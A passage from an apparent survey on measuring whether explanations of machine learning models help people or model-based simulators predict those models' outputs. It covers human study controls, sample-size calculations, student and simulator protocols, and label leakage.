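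Participants also need a round with unexplained examples, because people can learn a good deal from examples alone. One of Hase and Bansal's two datasets consists of personal records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants predicted the model's output with about 71% accuracy on average before they saw any explanation. Without this baseline, researchers might have attributed all of that accuracy to the explanations. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, gave their 1,250 participants no explanations at all. Each participant looked at a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher. People did well even with algorithms built on large language models, if the algorithm followed a single, recognisable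 concept and applied it much as the participant would. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to random, even for some very simple algorithms.

The third control, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, stops people from scoring well just by knowing the task. The invented figures below, for a model that is right on 90% of inputs, compare someone who always gives the correct answer with someone who partly understands the model.

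| Participant | Correct outputs predicted | Incorrect outputs predicted | Score on ordinary inputs | Score on a balanced set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the task, ignores the model | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Partly understands the model | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |

On ordinary inputs, the participant who understands more about the model gets the lower score. Hase and Bansal also balanced the labels so that always answering "positive" would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, they gave each edit an even chance of changing the output.

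Balancing was even more necessary in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022). The question-answering system was right on 617 of 676 questions, so a participant who always expected it to be right would have scored 91%. The researchers drew 50 questions that the system had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered incorrectly, and asked people to judge which were which. (In the earlier notation, this tests knowledge of z, the model's errors.) Participants who saw only the question and the system's answer were right 58.17% of the time. Accuracy rose to 63.50% when they also saw the system's answers to two simpler questions that made up the main one. For a question about the mother of a company's co-founder, these would ask who the co-founder was and then who his mother was.

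A test set balanced between correct and incorrect model outputs has a higher share of errors than ordinary use, so a ten-point gain on it does not imply a ten-point gain in practice. Reporting participants' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect outputs lets readers work out both figures. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, instead reports how often participants chose the model's class and how often those same answers matched the true class.

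The last control is to make participants answer every item. Suppose an explanation gives a rule that is always right but applies to only 10 of 100 inputs. A participant who is allowed to skip the other 90 will score 100%. Someone with a broader rule who answers all 100 and gets 80 right will appear to have learned less. If both must answer everything, the first participant will have to guess on 90 items and will score about 55%.

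Hase and Bansal conclude that any improvement between rounds must come from the explanations. This is slightly too strong, because by the last round participants have also seen the examples again and are answering the questions for the second time. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend randomly assigning some participants to do the same task without explanations, which would remove the effect of practice from the comparison. Practice probably did not matter much in Hase and Bansal's study, since accuracy barely changed with several of the methods.

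### What five explanation methods achieved

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for a second dataset and method, and the study collected 2,166 responses from 39 complete or partial tests. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four methods. Anchor searches for a short rule, such as the presence of one word, that nearly guarantees the output. The prototype method shows the most similar example from a stored set. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output. The composite method combines LIME with the other three.

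The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
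| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two results, LIME on income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are clearly above zero. Even these deserve some caution, because about one of the table's 20 comparisons would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold if no explanation had any effect. The prototype method is also a classifier itself, so participants who used it alone were predicting a different network from the one LIME explained.

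In one failure, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Only 7 of the 13 answers given after explanations predicted the change. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" leads to a positive output, which doesn't help predict the output once the word is removed. LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, so its explanation didn't show that these edits would matter.

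Some participants in the forward test struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to use it. A method could therefore fail this test because its explanations are hard to remember, even if people understood them at the time.

### How many answers a study needs

A result that is not significant may mean that an explanation does nothing, or that the study was too small to tell. Suppose people predict 65% of outputs without explanations and 70% with them. If separate groups supply the two figures, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

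n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.70, n is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025 = 1,372, or roughly 1,400 answers per condition. A rise to 75% would need only about 325, because doubling the difference divides the requirement by about four.

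Each figure in Hase and Bansal's table is based on 179 to 320 responses. Comparing people with themselves gives more information per response than comparing separate groups, but their study could still easily miss a gain of five points.

The formula also assumes that every answer is independent, which is optimistic when one person gives 20 of them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated classifier would label curves. In the group with the best explanations, 51 people made 20 predictions each and averaged 69%. If they had all been equally able, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 23.7 points, so some people were much better at the task than others. As a result, the group's 1,020 answers estimated its average only about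 as precisely as 190 independent answers would have. Recruiting more people therefore usually helps more than asking each person more questions.

Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, which they estimated was enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. They also decided in advance that a loss of accuracy under 10 points would be negligible, and tested whether they could rule out a larger one. They needed this second test because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the difference is small. When they compared the two best sets of explanations, the difference was 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore neither established a difference nor ruled out a loss of more than 10 points.

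### Who learns from an explanation, and in what form

Each curve in that experiment was a random wiggle with either a peak or a valley added somewhere along it, which determined the curve's class. Participants had no prior knowledge to draw on. The highlighting marked only the location of the peak or valley, so participants could see it during the test without being shown the answer. Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighting so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch. Average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively. Guessing would give 50%.

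With perfectly placed highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% coverage, nobody got more than 75% right. Poorer explanations thus mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, or something close to it. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could say that the classifier looked for peaks and valleys. The others may have learned to respond to the right shapes without being able to describe them, since the data were abstract and the question asked for only a short written answer.

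The form of an explanation matters as well as its accuracy. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 participants a summary of how a neural network classified wines or mushrooms. The summary was a small decision tree, the weights of a linear formula, or a mixture of the two. Each participant made 40 predictions, some with the summary in view and some without. Participants given the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of outputs for mushrooms with it in view and 63.9% without it. For wines, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. For participants given weights, removing the summary made no significant difference, which suggests that people found weights easier to remember.

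Neither form was better overall. The tree did better than the weights on mushrooms with the summary in view (78.7% to 65.6%), but the weights did better on wines from memory (72.3% to 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since the mushroom attributes were less linearly related to the output. The people who made predictions without a summary had seen it on other trials, so the experiment compares the two forms but does not establish how much either adds to examples alone.

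In a second task, participants had to change one attribute of an item so that the network's output would change. With wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from the tree. Both summaries agreed with the network on 90% of the test items, but a summary can do that and still misplace the boundary between classes. People who learned from the tree tended to make small changes, probably because they remembered its thresholds, and a change that just crosses the tree's threshold may well not cross the network's boundary.

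### Changing an output instead of predicting it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue that predicting a model's outputs is too demanding a test for people who have seen only a few examples. A person may learn that certain words push a model toward one label without knowing how it weighs them against everything else in a text. They therefore asked 173 crowdworkers to guess whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, and then to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label. The edits could not change what the review reported about the stay. People are only about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews, so knowledge of the task was little help in predicting the classifier.

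During training, the classifier's confidence and any explanation updated as participants typed, so they could test their theories. After every two training reviews came one test review without explanations, so participants didn't have to remember what they had learned for long. The results for BERT, the more complex of the two classifiers, were as follows.

| Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped to the other label | Average fall in confidence on test reviews (points) |
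| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights plus 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The linear imitation is a simple word-weighting model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's outputs. The cue words are the 20 words that this linear model associates most strongly with each label.

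None of the explanations significantly improved participants' guesses, but those given the weights and cue words were by far the best at editing, doing more than twice as well on both measures as those with no explanation. These results are compatible because participants can remember a few listed words and work them into a review without knowing how the classifier will label the whole review. Around one in five edits did use the listed words. An editing test is useful to a developer who wants to know whether outsiders could learn to fool a model, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict its ordinary behaviour.

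### Predictable models and their mistakes

Researchers want people to be able to predict a model partly in the hope that they will then notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its formula. The researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded price for each, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

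In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst. Yet on ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature one. Participants would have done better by following the model, since its estimates were more accurate than theirs on average. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so this null result is stronger evidence than most.

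The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the price it predicted was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where participants had estimated every price before they knew there was a model and could see their own figure when they made their final estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the earlier gap. People may have been so occupied with the formula that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms, or a good guess at the model's excessive price may have raised their own estimate. The gap returned in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask participants to guess the model's price,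 so those guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, seeing the formula made almost no difference.

In the terms used earlier, the two-feature formula improved people's knowledge of g but not of z. To recognise an error, they also had to compare the model's price with what such an apartment should cost. A high simulatability score therefore does not guarantee that people will catch a model's mistakes, and an evaluator who cares about mistakes should test separately whether people catch them.

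### Ratings and measured benefit

Asking people whether an explanation helped would be much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal had people answer the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a seven-point scale, then checked whether higher ratings went with correct predictions in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and on income records between −2.6 and +5.3. A weak relationship is still possible, but a one-point difference in rating is a poor guide to whether the person can predict the model. The composite explanations were among the best rated on income records, at 5.10, but raised accuracy there by only 0.33 percentage points.

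Baer and colleagues found much the same. In the two groups with the worst highlighting, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect highlighting. Ratings correlated somewhat with accuracy in that group (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly not in the others.

People's confidence in a particular answer may be more informative than their opinion of the explanation. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants who used the paper's own method rated their confidence at an average of 2.95 out of 4 when they answered correctly and 2.32 when they did not. But greater confidence in a model doesn't always change what people do. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula reported more confidence in the model than those whose eight-feature formula was hidden, but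 their estimates were just as far from the model's predictions.

Davis and colleagues also object to trust as a measure because designers can raise it directly, for instance with an explanation that obscures what a system can do. They would rather let trust develop as people use a system that works, and judge explanations by comparing how well people perform a task with and without them.

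## Using models in place of people in the prediction test

Detecting a five-point gain takes nearly 1,400 human answers per condition, and every new explanation method needs new participants. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the participants with models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The two ways of doing this differ in when the substitute model sees the explanations.

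A student model receives explanations only during training, much like Hase and Bansal's participants in the forward test, who had to predict from memory. A simulator model receives them when it predicts, like their participants in the counterfactual test. Its input might be the review "This sequel is a delight" with an explanation of that review's label, or with explanations of other reviews' labels.

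### Training a student on explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the explained model the teacher. The evaluator collects the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs, along with an explanation of each output, and trains two students to imitate the teacher. One student learns from the inputs and outputs alone, while the other also gets the explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations. If g(x) is the teacher's output for input x and s(x) is a student's, the student's simulation accuracy is

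A(s, g) = E[1{s(x) = g(x)}],

where 1{·} equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over new inputs. The explanations are worth the second student's accuracy minus the first's. The correct labels, f, do not appear anywhere in the calculation.

Under this protocol, an "explanation" that listed all of the teacher's parameters would let a student copy the teacher perfectly, although no person could learn anything from it. To close this loophole, Pruthi and colleagues allow only explanations in a form that people can read, such as highlighted words, and include students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

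Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of teaching a student model with highlights. The first penalises the student during training if its attention weights differ from the highlighting. The second also trains the student to predict which words the explanation highlights. To check that students can learn from good explanations, the researchers used film reviews in which people had marked the important passages. With 600 training reviews, the attention penalty raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the marks at random, with a correlation of −0.72.

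In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier that labelled 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Each attribution method highlighted the 10% of words it ranked highest.

| Highlights during training | BERT student, 2,000 reviews, attention penalty | BERT student, 8,000 reviews, extra task | Recurrent student, 2,000 reviews, attention penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.6% | 94.9% | 82.1% |
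| Random words | 92.4% | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| Label code | 88.3% | 93.8% | 72.4% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

Attention and integrated gradients helped most overall, while LIME barely helped the BERT students. Attention was also among the best methods for a recurrent student that had no attention mechanism and learned through the extra task. This suggests that attention did not do well only because the penalty acts on the student's own attention.

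The label code is a deliberately empty explanation that highlights the first 10% of the words if the output is positive and the next 10% if it is negative. Anyone who saw it at test time could read off the output without error, but students do not see it then. In the table, they did worse with it than with no explanation, probably because it directed them to irrelevant words. The exception was the recurrent student without attention, given 4,000 reviews, which reached 77.4% with the label code and 75.8% with random highlights, compared with 71.1% with none. In that case, having a second task seems to have helped regardless of which words were highlighted, so an evaluator should compare explanations with random highlights as well as with no highlights.

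The gains also depend on how much data the student has. In a question-answering experiment, the best way of using explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples but almost nothing with 16,000, because a student with enough examples can learn to imitate the teacher without explanations. The score therefore partly measures how many examples an explanation can replace.

Since results could depend on the choice of student, Pruthi and colleagues compared the rankings of attribution methods across students and ways of teaching them. The average agreement between rankings was 0.52, on a scale from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement). When only a student's training settings changed, the rankings stayed almost the same, with an agreement of 0.95. Agreement with rankings by sufficiency and comprehensiveness was moderate, at 0.39.

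Pruthi and colleagues also tried the protocol on 30 crowdworkers, in three groups of ten. Each worker studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 without. The classifier had got half of the reviews wrong. Average accuracy was 68% after LIME highlights, 69% after attention highlights and 75% after random ones. None of the differences was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.14), so the trial is no evidence that random highlights are better. The trial was too small to settle the question. By the formula in the previous section, telling 69% from 75% takes about 870 independent answers per group, and each group made only 200 predictions. The student models' ranking may hold for people, but this trial does not support it.

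### Label leakage and a score that adjusts for it

Student models can learn from highlights, but many written explanations include facts that are not in the input. Evaluators often want to know whether such an explanation makes sense of the output it accompanies. A simulator that sees the explanation can test this directly, but the explanation may give away the output, a problem called label leakage. Hase and colleagues proposed the leakage-adjusted simulatability score to correct for this.

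Their simulator was T5, a language model that they trained to predict the explained model's outputs. During training they randomly withheld either the input or the explanation, so that the same simulator could afterwards make three predictions for each item: one from both, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, it counts as leaking. For item i, let

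- aᵢ = 1 if the prediction from the input and explanation is correct,
- bᵢ = 1 if the prediction from the input alone is correct,
- kᵢ = 1 if the prediction from the explanation alone is correct,

and let each be 0 otherwise. Then:

LAS₀ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over items with kᵢ = 1

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, and that the simulator's correct predictions are as follows.

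| Invented example | Items | Correct with input and explanation | Correct with input alone | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 13 | −0.05 |

The ordinary simulatability gain is (92 − 73) / 100 = 0.19. The adjusted score is (0.25 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.10, because the 20 explanations that did not give the answer away get the same total weight as the 80 that did. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation of an answer will often make the answer obvious. Using their simulator, they estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

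The adjustment can change which explanations score higher. On the commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.31% of one model's outputs from that model's explanations, slightly more than the 90.11% of human answers it predicted from human explanations. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.73 points and the model's scored −1.31, which is not clearly different from zero.

High leakage rates are also the score's main weakness. Suppose that 99 of the 100 explanations leak, and the simulator gets 99 of those items right with the explanation and 74 without it, so that LAS₁ is about 0.25. The one remaining item determines half of the score. LAS is 0.63 if that item's explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and −0.37 if it does the reverse. If that explanation leaks too, LAS₀ has no items to average and the score is undefined. Pruthi and colleagues raised this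 objection, and pointed out that an explainer that reveals the answer in all but one case could get a high score. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the number of non-leaking items and the two halves of the score separately.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found evidence that the leakage-adjusted score can fail in practice. They compared explanations generated from a label alone with explanations generated from the label and the full input. Explanations generated from the label alone can't describe anything specific to the item, and the score was meant to handle this case, but they scored 0.068, compared with 0.047 for the others. The difference is small, and the score did correctly penalise explanations generated from only one of the two parts of the input.

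The simulator's results also differ from people's. Three members of Hase and colleagues' team acted as simulators for 600 items. Their classifications of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), though they could name the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as not leaking. The correlation was only 0.29 for whether an explanation helped, made no difference or misled. Of the 159 items on which an explanation corrected T5's prediction, it also corrected the person's on 50. In many of the other cases, the person had predicted correctly without the explanation.

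### Explaining other inputs

Leakage about the test item is impossible if the simulator never sees an explanation of that item. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on this principle. The simulator was GPT-4, then the leading language model. For each test question, its prompt contained the ten most similar training questions, the explained model's answers to them and, in some conditions, explanations of those answers. Like a student, the simulator had to apply what it learned to a new case, but it learned from a single prompt rather than through training.

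The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and flattery of users. Mills and colleagues chose questions without an objective answer, so that knowing the task would not be enough to predict the model's answers. They generated the questions from templates with five interchangeable phrases and reserved some phrases for the test set. The models to be explained were two small language models of the time, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

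The simulator had to predict the probability that the model would answer yes. If the true probability is y and the predicted one is ŷ, the error for a question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

y log(y / ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) / (1 − ŷ)),

which is zero for a perfect prediction. With natural logarithms, predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 gives an error of about 0.09.

None of the four kinds of explanation (contrasting examples, written explanations, attention and integrated gradients) reliably reduced GPT-4's error. For one model, its average error was 0.10 without explanations and between 0.09 and 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. The clearest success was on questions about flattery, where contrasting examples reduced the error for one of the models from 0.19 to 0.15.

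A null result like this could mean that the explanations were poor or that GPT-4 failed to use them. Mills and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the language model being explained with a simple formula and giving GPT-4 explanations they knew to be informative. A vague description of how the formula weighed each phrase lowered the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least of a simple model. Ten people also worked on part of the benchmark for 40 hours each, and overall they did not clearly benefit from any of the methods. On hiring decisions, though, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4. Without explanations, GPT-4 had mostly predicted better than the people.

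### Simulated users and real fraud analysts

Evaluators can also replace people with an ordinary machine learning model instead of a language model. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this through simulated user evaluations, in which the model gets exactly the information that participants in a planned study would see. For each explanation method, the evaluator compiles a dataset of this information with the right answer to each of the study's questions, and trains a separate model on it. The evaluator then compares the models' accuracy on new questions. Depending on what the study asks, the right answer might be the explained model's output, whether that output would rise if one feature increased, or whether the explained model's training data contained a particular error.

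Chen and colleagues intend this as a screening step. If a model given thousands of examples cannot extract anything useful from an explanation, people probably can't either, so there is little point in recruiting them. A model's success doesn't show that people would succeed, because people have limited time and may misread an explanation that contains the answer. In forward simulation, the model sees the explanation of the output it has to predict, so an explanation that only encodes the output would pass the screening. Chen and colleagues advise evaluators to act only on statistically significant gaps between explanations. In their three test cases, significant gaps for simulated users matched significant gaps for people.

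Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, checked the approach against an earlier study of professional fraud analysts. The analysts had reviewed online purchases, each described by 112 features, using a fraud model's score and, in three conditions, an attribution listing the six most important features. As simulated users, Martin and colleagues trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) on 1,000 transactions and tested them on the same 500 that the analysts had seen in each condition. The forests predicted whether a purchase was actually fraudulent, so the test was of f rather than g in the earlier notation.

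The measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better.

| Information shown with the transaction | Fraud model alone | Simulated users | Analysts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Score and LIME | 0.164 | 0.103 | 0.116 |

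TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP are attribution methods for models made of decision trees. Neither the analysts nor the simulated users did significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues reasonably count this agreement as support for simulated users, but two studies can easily both find no significant difference if they are too small to detect one. LIME came last in both, though not significantly. Each condition used different transactions, and the fraud model also did worst on those used for LIME, so they may have been harder.

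Martin and colleagues also wanted to rule out that the simulated users merely repeated the fraud model's score. The simulated users had lower regret than the fraud model in every condition, so they must have used something besides the score. It need not have been the explanation, because they also had lower regret than the fraud model when they saw only the score and the transaction's features, with no explanation.

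The match was weaker for individual transactions. Martin and colleagues measured how well the simulated users' outputs distinguished the transactions that analysts had called fraudulent from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were between 0.675 and 0.731, about the same as for the fraud model's score (0.695 to 0.734), so simulating the analysts did not improve predictions of their decisions about individual transactions.

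### Correct predictions without the explanation

Language models are convenient simulators because they can read almost any explanation without special training. They can also already do most of the tasks researchers use to test explanations. In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reported how much this prior ability affects the scores.

The study repeats and extends ConSim, a 2025 framework. A simulator reads a description of a classification task, 20 example texts with the classifier's labels and, in most conditions, an explanation. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts without explanations. The researchers tested attributions, written explanations and concept explanations, which use lists of typical words to describe patterns in the classifier's internal activity. They used six datasets and four simulators with up to about 15 billion parameters.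 The classifier was right on half of the texts.

In the most basic condition, the simulator received only the task description and the class names, with no information about the particular classifier. Half of the classifier's outputs were incorrect, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, but scores exceeded 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Simulators probably matched these errors because the same texts are difficult for both models. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs is therefore a weaker safeguard when the simulator tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

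Adding examples and explanations to the prompt changed little. Any two versions led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time. Concept explanations typically raised the average score by one to three points with three of the simulators, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without. In one test, the simulator predicted whether the classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One concept method associated dentists with "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another identified only words such as "Professor" as evidence against the label. Both had an average score of 0.712.

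On IMDB film reviews, simulators that saw only the class names gave the correct label more than 90% of the time. Under every version of the prompt, they agreed with the classifier on 45% to 53% of reviews, about what would be expected from the classifier's 50% accuracy. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's labels. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce those labels, even where the simulator disagreed with them, generally lowered its score.

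The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the simulators ignored them. The gains were clearest on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less. The simulators answered without step-by-step reasoning, and larger or reasoning models may behave differently.

To check whether the simulator is using the explanations, an evaluator should compare its predictions, item by item, with those it makes when it has no information about the explained model. The most revealing items are those the explained model gets wrong. If the simulator still gives the correct label on them, it is solving the task itself instead of predicting the model's answers. If explanations hardly change its predictions, the evaluator should supply one known to be informative, as Mills and colleagues did. If the simulator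 doesn't respond to that either, it is unsuitable for the test. If it does respond, the original explanations are more likely to have been at fault.

ConSim's own remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to work out what each class is from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then succeed by revealing which name belongs to which class. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows this with a baseline that explains each class by its own name, so that "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon", and gives no information about how the classifier decides. When the real class names were visible, this baseline was no better than no explanation (the difference was 0.002). With the names hidden, it scored 0.022 higher than the best real concept method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. An evaluator who hides class names should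 include this baseline, because a method that scores below it may only have helped the simulator guess the names.

### Conflicting rankings from students and simulators

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth scored the same explanations with both a simulator and student models. The explained models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, the simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw the explained model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer. For the student test, Hong and Roth trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the explained model's answers, using either the answers alone or the answers and explanations. The student then answered the second question without an explanation.

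The table shows how much the percentage of exactly predicted answers changed for two of the three explained models. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Hong and Roth used an attribution method to find the important sentences and words, then turned these into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3, simulator | Llama-3, student | Mistral, simulator | Mistral, student |
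| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

For Llama-3, the most important sentence ranked second of the six with the simulator and effectively last with the student. For Mistral, explanations written after the answer ranked fourth with the simulator and first with the student. Only chains of thought did well on both tests. Hong and Roth conclude that the simulator test measures whether an explanation helps with an immediate prediction, while the student test measures whether it contains something to learn.

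Part of the conflict may have a simpler cause. In Hong and Roth's formal description, the simulator receives the passage, but the prompt they print contains only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. The student does read the passage. If the simulator worked from the printed prompt, a quoted sentence gave it text it otherwise lacked, while the student gained no new text. A random sentence from the passage raised the simulator's score for Llama-3 by about 4.5 points, so extra text alone helps somewhat, but the sentence selected by the attribution helped far more.

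Chains of thought also seem to help largely by conveying facts about the passage. When the simulator predicted Llama-3's answers, Llama-3's own chains of thought added 24.0 points, while Qwen2.5's added 22.8. Most of the benefit was therefore not specific to the model being explained. In one published example, the chain of thought states that the passage does not mention the office that the second question asks about, which strongly suggests that the model will decline to answer.

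The results also depend on the choice of simulator. For Llama-3, the most important sentence added 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini as the simulator but only 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1, though chains of thought still added 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1.

An evaluator can find conflicts between the simulator and student tests only by running both on the same explanations and test items, with more than one simulator and more than one student. The simulators and students should get the same source text whether or not they also get explanations. Otherwise, an explanation that only quotes the text could improve their predictions without revealing anything about the model. Swapping in another model's explanations then shows how much of any improvement is specific to the model being explained. If the rankings still conflict, the better guide is the test that more closely resembles the intended use, which is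 the simulator test if people will see an explanation while predicting and the student test if they will not. A human trial could then focus on the few explanations that the two tests rank differently.

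## Testing the explanations that language models write

To compute a removal-based score, an evaluator has to know which input words to delete, but a written explanation does not specify them. The explanation "The reviewer found the film slow and the humour stale" repeats "slow" and "stale" from the invented review but replaces "jokes" with "humour". Another explanation might cite something not in the review, such as the tendency of sequels to disappoint. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a test that starts from the input. The evaluator finds a change to the input that alters the output, then checks whether the explanation mentions that change.

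### Inserting a word

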